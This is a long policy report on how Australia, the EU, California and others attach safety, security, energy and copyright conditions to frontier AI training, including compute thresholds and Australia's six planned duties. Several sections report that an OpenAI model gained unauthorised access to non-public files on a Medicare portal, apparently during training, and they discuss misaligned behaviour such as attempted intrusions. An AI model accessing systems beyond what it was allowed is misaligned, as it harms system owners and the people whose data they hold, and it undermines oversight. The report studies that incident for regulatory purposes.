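# National laws on frontier AI training: combining investment with safety, security and copyright conditions

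## What frontier AI training is and why countries want to host it

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies do it, mostly in the United States. Several other governments want to host some of it and set terms for how developers test and guard their models, where the electricity comes from, and whether developers pay writers and musicians for copying their works. The European Union and South Korea have laws in force that impose some of these terms. Australia has proposed a package that covers all of them but has not yet legislated it.

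In April 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, met the Australian Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training in the country, "particularly copyright reform", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). In a briefing note covered by The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*, Treasury officials put Anthropic's proposed investment at US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) and described it as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic wanted to know what it would owe rights holders, above all the "long tail" of small ones it cannot easily find, but it did not ask for an outright exemption. In October 2025 the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception,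 which would let people copy works for computational analysis without permission.

Chalmers and the rest of the cabinet could keep the law as it stood and risk losing the site, give developers the legal certainty they wanted in return for the investment alone, or grant it with further conditions. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, argued for conditions in a speech on 15 July 2026. He said that because AI needs land, energy and computing power, "we can set the terms", but only before the companies have built (quoted in Furze, 2026, *Australia Just Set the Terms for AI*). Developers, in turn, worry that a later government can change the terms once they have built, which may be part of why they ask for certainty in law.

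### From raw data to a released model

An imaginary model with round numbers shows what the developer actually does, and where a legislator can step in.

The developer first gathers web pages, books, computer code, images and licensed archives. Suppose the text comes to 20 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The developer copies all the data onto its own storage and filters it. Copyright law applies directly to this copying, and the location of the servers matters because infringement depends at least partly on where the copying takes place, according to *Training AI in Australia*, a briefing by the intellectual property law firm FB Rice. Legislators can set rules at this stage on what developers may copy, whom they must pay and which personal data they must leave out.

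The developer also needs a data centre. For training, this is a building or campus that holds tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together closely enough to work on a single calculation, with the power and cooling to run them. Governments have a second point of control through planning approval, grid connection and water supply, powers they held long before anyone trained an AI model.

At the start of the training run, the model is a very large set of numbers with random values. The chips pass a stretch of text through those numbers to predict the next token, compare the prediction with the actual next token, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this across the whole body of data. The final numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes,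 which fits on a portable drive.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only those.) The imaginary model comes to 6 × 10¹² × 2×10¹³, or 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, the run lasts about 35 days and draws very roughly 150 megawatts, cooling included. Real developers repeat and abandon runs, so the full bill is higher. Legislators find the figure convenient because a developer can estimate it before starting, and some laws use it as a threshold for extra duties. At this third point a law can require notice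 of the run, guards on the weights, or a safety and security framework, which is the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

After the main training run, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples and on tasks the developer can grade, and tests what the model can do. At this stage, a law can require independent evaluation (tests by a body the developer does not control) and prompt reports when something goes wrong. Rules that begin only at release come late, because the model already exists by this stage and the developer's staff are probably using it.

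The developer releases the model by either publishing the weights or keeping them and selling access. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the imaginary model takes 2×10¹⁵ operations. Sixty billion such answers would take as many operations as the whole training run. A service that gives a billion answers a day reaches that total in two months, so inference also fills enormous data centres. Conditions on sale or use are the last point of control, and a government can apply them to its own market wherever the training took place.

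### Who trains frontier models, and where

At the end of 2026, the leading developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Abigail Bradshaw, head of Australia's cyberintelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors (Information Age, *'Matter of urgency'*, 2026). According to Thomson Reuters, much of the training also takes place in the United States, where developers can argue that their copying is "fair use". American courts have not yet settled how far that defence applies in AI cases.

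Computing capacity is more concentrated than rankings by annual investment suggest. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) reports that Australia drew A$10 billion of data centre investment in 2024, second only to the United States. Yet Anthropic reportedly wants 1.4 gigawatts of capacity there, and Belinda Dennett, head of the lobby group Data Centres Australia, told Capital Brief that this almost equals the capacity of the entire existing Australian industry. She added that the investment might not go ahead.

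### Hosting training, hosting inference, owning a developer

In September 2026 Anthropic signed its first Australian lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus on farmland about 250 kilometres from Brisbane. The campus is due to start coming online in 2027 and would have about fourteen times the power of the hypothetical training run described above. But *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that one source told Reuters the campus is for inference rather than training. *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive warned in the same week that the company could not invest in Australian training centres under current copyright settings. The copyright rules that developers cite as an obstacle to training evidently did not stop a very large inference project.

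Training and inference sites differ in engineering as well as in law. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together or connected by very fast links, but the site can be far from any customer. Inference consists of separate requests that many sites can share, and being near the customer shortens the wait. A developer therefore has a wider choice of countries for training than for serving a particular market, which gives it more bargaining power when it negotiates over training.

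*Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), an article in The Strategist, likens training to a fuel refinery and inference to a petrol station. Both are worth having, it argues, but only the refinery gives a country a critical place in the value chain. It names Canada and Japan as places where developers might go instead of Australia. The writer runs Good Ancestors, which has proposed a permit scheme for AI training. The comparison only partly holds, because a refinery has to ship its fuel physically, while a developer can send finished weights abroad over a cable when the run ends. Unless the law provides otherwise, the host country then keeps the data centre but not the model.

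Having a domestically owned developer is different from hosting a training site. It puts the directors, senior researchers and company records within reach of the national courts, even though the company may rent its machines on another continent. The Queensland lease has an American developer, a Singaporean builder (Zerra DC) and an Australian site. The *National AI Plan* counts more than 1,500 Australian AI companies, but officials at the September inquiry complained that the country had no locally trained cutting-edge model. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, describes the national choice as building an AI industry or renting one from abroad (Charlton, in *Speech to AFR AI Summit*). A foreign company's training site would fall between the two, because the training would take place in Australia but Australians would own neither the company nor the weights.

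### What a host hopes to gain

Money is the most visible attraction. Between 2023 and 2025 companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than A$100 billion, with Zerra DC's campus alone accounting for about A$30 billion. These plans cover data centres of every kind, and a good part of the cost of any AI site goes on imported chips. Professor Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, doubts that training money would follow a change in the law. Walsh told The Queenslander that companies lobby in Australia because its digital laws set precedents elsewhere, and that they don't intend to put much effort or money into training there. The Next Web's *Australia's AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag* reports that frontier developers have told the government copyright is their "main barrier" to building training operations, though they have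 an obvious interest in saying so.

Officials also hope that training sites will create skilled jobs. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told the inquiry that the sites would "bring some of our best and brightest home", and pointed to Australians who had already left Silicon Valley to join the government's AI Safety Institute. Those people returned for jobs in a public institute when the country had no training site, so their example gives only limited support to her claim.

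The security agencies care most about access. Bradshaw said the directorate already uses the most advanced models but depends entirely on a digital connection to the United States. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, does not want the military to rely on technology abroad "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". These worries are serious, but they are mostly about inference (running a model) rather than training it. A copy of the weights running in an Australian data centre would keep working if the connection to the United States were cut, wherever the model had been trained. Local hardware would not by itself stop a foreign owner from withdrawing the service.

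The argument that does depend on training is that hosting it gives a government influence over developers. Bradshaw suggested that Australia could oblige developers to give the government early access to their newest models, so that it could test them and propose safety improvements. Bradshaw said the directorate currently hears about abnormal behaviour by AI agents largely through the media and voluntary conversations. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reached a similar view after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics reporting service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends continuing to encourage frontier firms to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, expressly to maximise leverage over them.

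Walsh sees "absolutely no benefit" to national security in letting an overseas company train its models in the country. That seems close to right if the government only provides the land. The gain Bradshaw describes would come from requiring the developer to open its model to inspection. The training site matters because a developer with billions of dollars invested in the country has more to lose by refusing inspection.

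### What a host may bear

The main concern is how much power data centres use. They used about 4 terawatt-hours in Australia's National Electricity Market in 2024, some 2% of grid supply, and the market operator expected that demand to triple by 2030. At full load all year, the campus near Brisbane would use about 19 terawatt-hours, well above the 2030 forecast for all data centres in the market. Actual use will be lower, and Zerra DC expects to buy renewable power and pay for its own grid connection. Charlton's speech cites PJM, the largest American electricity market, as a warning. PJM's market monitor blamed data centres for sharp price rises, and a typical family there faces paying about US$70 a month more by 2028. *Getting it right* (2026), PM&C's consultation paper on large data centres and AI training, says that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment", but that large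 data centres must not push up household bills or threaten scarce water. Energy and water rules apply equally to inference and training sites.

Creators fear that the government will weaken protection of their work to attract investment. Micah Heathwood, of the Canberra band dogworld, found that someone had scraped several of the band's songs to train an AI model without consent. Jennifer Mills, chair of the Australian Society of Authors, says writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their work. Developers already train on Australian works abroad, so keeping training out of Australia would not stop that use. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that rights holders now have "very limited control and payment", and her department thinks hosting would give the government more say over compensation. Josephine Johnston, head of the Copyright Agency, which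 collects licence fees for creators, fears that weaker protections would make Australia the "data laundering" centre of the world. Whether hosting leaves creators better or worse off depends on what the law requires of developers in return for permission.

The risks of theft and accidents are harder to estimate. A training site holds unreleased models, whose weights a thief could copy onto a portable drive. An inference site holds weights too, so Queensland will need to guard them even if nobody trains a model there. Accidents can also affect countries with no frontier training, as the Medicare breach did. PM&C's reviewers expect more such incidents and judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. A host country takes on a valuable target and responsibility for whatever escapes from its own data centres, but a country that declines to host still faces accidents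 and has fewer ways to hold the developer accountable for them.

### Four goals

Nearly everything governments ask for in these bargains falls under investment, safety, security or the fair treatment of creators. Investment means the capital, machines and skilled jobs that a site brings, less the burden on residents from its use of power, water and land. Safety means preventing severe harm from a model, whether someone misuses it or it acts in ways its developer did not intend. Security means protecting weights and data centres from theft and sabotage, and keeping the country's own access to models if a foreign supplier or a cable fails. Fair treatment of creators means giving them some control over the copying of their works and paying them for it.

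A single legal provision can advance one of these goals and hinder another. A fee for copyrighted works helps creators but makes training more expensive than in countries without the fee. Outside evaluators improve the chances of catching a dangerous model, but each one with direct access to the weights is another person who could leak them.

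## How a law can attach conditions to training

A training condition is a legal requirement that a developer must meet to train a model, or to keep a benefit tied to training it. For example, a law could require the developer to guard its model weights from the first day of a training run. A parliament that wants such a rule must also decide what happens to a developer that ignores it, which developers fall under the country's law, and how large a model must be before the rule applies.

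### Four legal forms

The strictest form is a permit, which a developer must get from a regulator before starting a covered training run. The regulator can refuse the permit, attach conditions to it, or suspend it and halt the run. But it has to decide whether to approve the run before there is a model to test. It can inspect the data centre, the security plan and the list of data sources, but it has to guess what the finished model will be able to do. Waiting for approval is also expensive for the developer, which may have tens of thousands of chips standing idle.

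The European Union's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, requires notice rather than permission. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its training compute before the main run starts and, if the estimate is above the Act's threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer does not have to wait for an answer. It can argue in the notice that its model should be exempt from the extra duties, but those duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

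A standing duty, such as giving notice, binds every covered developer without any application. The regulator acts after a breach, usually with a fine. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Commission can enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. California also uses standing duties in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

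Australia also plans standing duties. On 10 November 2026 the government announced six for frontier developers, with a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It has not said how large the penalties would be. Their size matters because a developer that breaches a standing duty normally keeps its model, and one that has spent billions on a training run could treat a small fine as a running cost. The review of the Medicare breach recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government accepted that recommendation, which commits it only to considering such penalties.

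A government can instead leave training open to everyone and offer a benefit to developers that accept its conditions. Australia already does a mild version of this for data centres. The Australian Government published a list of expectations in March 2026 and said it would "prioritise proposals most closely aligned with these expectations" in its regulatory processes. Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* says the planned AI standards will also speed up approvals and simplify compliance checks. The agency that grants such a benefit enforces the conditions by withdrawing it, and how well this works depends on the benefit. Withdrawing a fast approval has no effect once the site is running. A subsidy can be reclaimed if the law provides for it. Legal protection remains useful to the developer for as long as it keeps training, so the agency can still enforce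 the conditions by threatening to withdraw it.

Good Ancestors proposed an AI training permit for Australia in June 2026. As The Strategist describes it, a developer would pay a fee and accept conditions. In return, it would get government help in getting power to its site sooner and certainty that copyright did not restrict its training. A developer without the permit could presumably still train in Australia on works it owned or had licensed. If a developer lost its permit, the government would not need to prosecute anyone, because rights holders could sue over any later copying. Parliament would have to decide in advance whether copies made under the permit would remain lawful after that, and whether the developer could keep using the model's weights.

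The last form is an agreement with one company. If it is a contract, either side can sue for breach or end the deal. Outsiders such as authors or neighbouring residents usually can't enforce it, and may never see the terms. A memorandum of understanding is weaker, since it normally creates no legal obligations and a company that breaks it suffers only embarrassment and a worse relationship with the government. Britain signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that set out voluntary cooperation. Agreements are quick to make and can deal with the details of a single site, but they don't bind later developers, which may demand better terms.

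Developers worried about a change of government will tend to prefer a contract to a standing duty, because the state has to pay if it breaks a contract. One of Australia's six planned duties is to comply with updated standards as the technology changes, so the requirements are meant to change over time.

It is still unclear what form Australia's conditions for training will take. The government intends to legislate in early 2027 and to include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* notes that the available information does not make clear what that phrase means. PM&C's September consultation paper has separate parts on "requirements" for large data centres and "conditions" for AI training. The conditions could be standing duties that bind everyone who trains AI in Australia. They could instead apply only to developers who accept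 a copyright settlement, in which case a developer could decline both and rely on licences or train elsewhere.

### Which developers a country's law can reach

A connecting factor is the fact that brings a developer under a country's law. Legislators mostly choose among the place of training, sale in the country's market, and the developer's seat (where it is incorporated or run from). For an American company that trains in Texas and sells to Texans, all three point to the United States, but in harder cases they point to different countries.

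Suppose a developer trains a model in Australia and sells it only abroad. A law based on the place of training would cover the model, but one based on the place of sale would not. Australian copyright law applies to the training, according to FB Rice. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's AI Act regulates only models that reach the EU market. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in Sweden, keep it off that market and have no obligations under the Act's rules for models. A seat test, based on where the developer is established, would cover the developer in the Australian example only if it had an Australian company. The law would have to specify whether a local subsidiary that runs the machines counts, or only the parent in San Francisco.

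A place test does not cover a developer that trains abroad and sells in the country, which is how most countries get their frontier models. The EU's test covers such a developer wherever it is based, and a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the Union before it sells there. The European Commission has also considered indirect sales. If an American developer supplies its model to a Canadian firm that builds it into an app for Europeans, the American developer is responsible for the model unless it has clearly ruled out any use on the EU market. If it has, the Canadian firm takes over the duties.

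Training across two countries is a problem mainly for a place test. A developer might split one run between linked sites, or do the main run in Norway and the later training in Australia. If each country counted only the operations on its own soil, a run of 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP divided equally would count as 6×10²⁵ in each, below a threshold of 10²⁶. To prevent this, a law could count the whole run wherever it took place and apply if any substantial part of it was local. The law would then need to define "substantial", or a developer could come under Australian law by briefly fine-tuning a model in Sydney. A sale test avoids the problem. A seat test does too, unless several companies train the model together. The Commission would usually hold the coordinator of such a consortium responsible.

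The most awkward case is a model that the developer trains and uses only inside the company, because it can still leak or break into someone else's computer. A place test or a seat test covers it easily, but under a sale test, coverage depends on how the company uses it. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that screens European customers for fraud would probably count as on the market, but one that only helps the company's researchers build the next model probably would not, even though it may be the company's most capable.

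This also makes the EU's early notice less reliable. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run and wants notice before then. But the duty covers models that the developer intends to sell in the Union, so a developer that is genuinely undecided can argue that it need not give notice.

A developer can avoid a place-of-training test by building its site in another country, a sale test by staying out of the market, and a seat test by moving its headquarters. A sale test works well in the EU because leaving such a large market costs a developer a great deal of revenue. Australia's market is much smaller, but a developer with a multibillion-dollar site near Brisbane cannot easily move it, which is a reason for Australia to use the place of training as well as sale. A seat test alone would apply to almost no one in Australia, because the leading developers are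 American and Chinese.

The Australian announcement refers to frontier companies "operating in" the country. That could plausibly cover a company that has only a training site there, or only customers. Until there is a bill, it is unclear whether the phrase also covers a foreign developer with no Australian office whose weights Australians download.

### Estimating training compute

Most of these laws are meant for a few developers, so they need a threshold, usually one of training compute. By the previous section's rule of thumb (six operations per weight, or parameter, for each token), a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes:

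C ≈ 6 × (2×10¹¹) × (1×10¹³) = 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP

A model trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations is 20% above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but uses only about an eighth of the compute needed to reach a threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would have extra duties under EU law, but not under a law with the higher threshold.

The European Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of it, would perform 1.2×10²⁵ operations in about 35 days. A host country has an advantage because its inspectors could count the chips and check the electricity records instead of relying on the developer's figures.

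Neither method is exact. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so the true figure behind an estimate of 1.2×10²⁵ could be anywhere from 8.4×10²⁴ to 1.56×10²⁵. A developer this close to the threshold could reasonably arrive at an estimate above or below it. If the estimate is below, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use during and after the run.

Compute also gives different results from a parameter count. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. One of its example language models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below that figure, because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5×10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10²³ FLOP and puts it above the figure.

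### What the formula misses

The formula assumes that every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For example, a model with a trillion parameters might use only 50 billion of them for each token and train on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6×10²⁵ FLOP if all the parameters are counted, which is well above the EU line, but 3×10²⁴ if only the active ones are, which is well below it. The lower figure is correct, so a law that counts compute treats this model like a far smaller one, even if the extra parameters make it more capable.

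Reinforcement learning adds compute that a developer would miss if it applied the formula only to its original data. After the main run, the model writes many attempts at a task, software or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights in favour of the better attempts. For example, a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 9×10²⁴ FLOP in its main run, just under the EU line. It then writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains on all of them. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, so this stage adds 6×10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.5×10²⁵, which is over the line.

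The Commission's guidelines count all compute that directly changes the weights, as well as the compute used to generate training data that isn't public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and for training a separate model that grades the model's outputs.

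Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent". Suppose the parent is the trillion-parameter model from the previous section, which took 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP to train. The student has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the parent. Training the student takes 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP and generating the parent's tokens takes another 2×10²⁴, for a total of 3.2×10²⁴. That is under a third of the EU threshold because the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent, even though the student may have gained much of the parent's skill.

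A developer could combine this with the gap for internal models by keeping the parent model for internal use outside the EU and selling Europeans only the student. It is uncertain whether the Commission would accept this, because its guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation in that passage. Counting the parent's compute would close the gap, but it would burden developers who distil another company's model, since they often don't know how much compute that model took to train.

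Companies that modify someone else's model have the same difficulty, and the Commission has set a rule for them. A company becomes responsible for a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that threshold is 4×10²⁴ FLOP. If the model is in the EU's top category and the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the company uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less compute, so very few companies currently exceed the threshold.

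### Compute, revenue and capability

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because cheaper chips bring ordinary developers above it and better training methods let strong models stay below it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

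The EU has ways to correct for this. Its top category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A model that passes 10²⁵ is presumed to belong there, but its developer can rebut the presumption with benchmark scores or forecasts of them. The developer bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters and the size of the data set, so the mixture-of-experts model above could still be included.

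A model's capabilities are closest to what legislators worry about, but nobody can measure them before training. Forecasts from smaller models help, but developers and regulators can disagree about them for months. A capability test therefore suits conditions on release or use much better than conditions on starting a training run.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small companies from costs they can't afford. California combines one with a compute threshold, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company with a few billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and fall below any revenue threshold.

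| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | As a guide, models above 10²³ FLOP that generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Models as capable as the most advanced, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above US$500 million in revenue |
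| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force | Systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further criteria |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with duties that rise with the developer's size |
| Australia, planned duties | Announced, no bill | Developers of the "most technologically advanced models", with no figure yet |

The EU's figure of 10²³ comes from the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind developers or courts, while 10²⁵ is in the Act itself. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. The American bill would let officials adjust its threshold by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It would also require the very largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, though developers themselves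 would not need a licence to train. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

For conditions that begin with the training run, a compute threshold is probably the best of these tests, as long as officials can change it without a new act of parliament. Developers above the threshold could be required to notify the regulator and apply basic security to the model weights, and a capability test could later decide which models need the heavier duties. Australia's wording does not yet include a number. A developer planning a 2028 training run there would have to predict how its model will compare with other developers' models two years from now. That prediction is hard to put in a business case for a multibillion-dollar site.

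## Australia's proposed AI standards

The Australian AI standards are planned legal requirements, not yet law, for large data centres, AI training and the companies that develop frontier models. The government developed them in stages between July and November 2026. It began with electricity, water and copyright, published conditions for training in September, and added safety duties for frontier developers after an OpenAI model got into a government website.

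### From guidance to a promise of legislation

In late 2025 the government still favoured light regulation. *Australian govt releases national AI plan* reports that the National AI Plan, released on 2 December, had priorities including data centre investment and retraining for workers whose jobs AI affects. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, offers "targeted laws where needed" and protections in proportion to the danger. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that the plan did not commit the government to any particular course of action. The plan also left the use of AI by defence, intelligence and police agencies to separate arrangements.

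In its April reply to an earlier Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) still compared AI to electricity. That comparison implies that most rules should apply to the industries that use AI, and that the few companies that train the models need little special attention.

White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes Prime Minister Albanese's speech of 15 July as a reversal, from voluntary standards to a mandatory framework across the whole of government. *AI in Australia's interests*, a joint media release by Albanese and two ministers, Ayres and Charlton, announced the standards and said that parliament should pass them early in 2027. The government also set up an Office of AI inside the Prime Minister's department, PM&C, with immediate effect. The office coordinates the design of the standards and brings together AI work from across government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia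 charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state and territory leaders, was to consider the approach in August. It had to be involved because the federal, state and territory governments share the power to approve data centres.

The ministers were most specific about data centres, whose operators would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply. They promised creators control over the use of their works in training. They said much less about dangerous models. The release includes safety among several requirements that the standards would make easier to verify, and the ministers promised a list of consumer safety priorities within weeks.

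That list, according to the Attorney-General's Department, includes a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety in workplaces that use AI, and consumer law changes covering practices such as surveillance pricing. Most of these protect people who use or encounter AI products. Only the duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety by design, comes close to regulating how models are trained.

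The ministers also said the framework would be the first of its kind any government had legislated. At most, this is true of combining data centre and training rules in one law. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were already in force, and some of them apply before training starts.

### What the September consultation asked

PM&C's consultation paper lists separate requirements for data centres and for training. Operators of large data centres would have to support the energy transition, use little water, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, consult local people and councils, and help to train workers. These requirements would apply whatever the data centre is used for. The inference campus near Brisbane would presumably have to meet them if the law covers sites already planned.

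The conditions for AI training cover safety and security, investment in local skills and research, and support for writers, musicians, artists and journalists. A company training a frontier model would also have to meet the conditions for data centres, since it would need a large one.

The two lists differ in how firmly PM&C worded their headings. The data centre headings are instructions, such as "Impose no net costs on consumers and communities". The training heading on safety, "Australia's security and safety will benefit from AI training", is a prediction rather than a requirement for developers.

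The three-week public consultation, from 18 September to 9 October, also focused mostly on data centres. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) listed six topics for comment: energy, water, community engagement and location, effects on infrastructure, workforce skills, and the thresholds at which different types of data centre would come under the rules. The list did not include model safety, copyright or the protection of model weights. The department said it was also consulting selected stakeholders directly, and it probably discussed the training conditions with developers and creators in those talks. The talks may produce a workable compromise, but outsiders will find it harder to tell who asked for what.

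### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model reached non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an online portal. OpenAI did not disclose this until September. The government commissioned a rapid review that month.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology to a parliamentary committee in October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This suggests the fault arose during training or testing, not in a product that a customer was using.

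If so, the incident exposes a gap in the September plan. OpenAI had no training site in Australia, so a condition on training in the country could not have applied to the model that entered the portal. A law could have covered OpenAI only on another basis, such as its having Australian customers. The duties that Albanese announced in November are broader because they apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia.

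The reviewers made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November, the day it announced the duties. Both deal with incident reports, but the duties are addressed to companies, while the recommendations are addressed to the government and largely concern how officials should prepare for and respond to incidents.

The announced reporting duty is also firmer than the reviewers' recommendation, because it is a promise to legislate. The reviewers only asked officials to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that involve AI agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the reviewers set no reporting rule or start date.

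The review is broader than the announcement in one respect, though, because it includes misaligned behaviour, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, whether or not any harm follows. If a model under test tried to enter a hospital's computers and failed, that would be misaligned behaviour, but the developer might decide that it was not an "incident", the word used in reports of the planned duty. Failed attempts are useful to a regulator as warnings, and they probably outnumber successful ones. If the bill defines incidents by the damage done, the regulator will not hear about failed attempts.

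### The six duties

Under the November announcement, frontier AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls across development and deployment
- take responsibility for serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- comply with the standards as the government updates them.

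All six apply to companies that operate in Australia or seek to, but they differ in how much of a company's work they cover. The table classifies them on the assumption that running a training site counts as operating in the country, which a bill would need to confirm.

| Duty | Training in Australia | Operation in Australia | What a bill must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Yes, because development includes training | Yes | How strong the controls must be, and whether they cover sites abroad |
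| Responsibility for serious risks | Probably | Yes | Whether this means managing the risks or paying for the damage |
| Independent evaluation | Only if testing starts before release | Yes | Who tests, when, and what follows a bad result |
| Rapid incident reporting | Probably | Yes | What counts as an incident, and the deadline |
| Published frameworks | Yes, if the framework must cover training | Yes | Whether a developer must follow what it publishes |
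| Updated standards | As far as the standards themselves cover it | Yes | Who can change them, and with how much notice |

Security controls are the clearest example of a duty that covers both. A developer would have to start protecting a model early in its development, before anyone outside the company can use it. An Australian inspector could visit a site in Queensland, but for a site in Texas the regulator would depend on documents, outside auditors or American officials, even if the law gave it the same powers over both sites.

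Responsibility for serious risks is the vaguest of the six. White writes in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to conduct risk assessments, which suggests a duty to look for dangers and reduce them. "Responsibility" could also mean liability, so that a developer would have to compensate people harmed by its model even if it had taken reasonable care. A risk assessment needs a team of specialists, whereas liability for a large cyberattack could run to billions of dollars, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. A company cannot estimate the cost of this duty until it knows which meaning the government intends.

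According to Xinhua, developers would have to *allow* independent evaluation. A developer could comply by giving testers access to a model and then release it whatever they found. To prevent that, parliament would have to add a power to delay or restrict a release, or at least require the developer to respond publicly to the findings. Testers who get a model a week before its release can find obvious faults, but the developer will have little time to fix any that require more training.

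Requiring developers to publish a framework has a similar weakness, because a developer that promises little can easily keep its promises. The duty is stronger if the regulator can reject an inadequate framework or fine a developer that breaks its own. White describes the disclosures as ongoing, so developers would at least have to keep them up to date.

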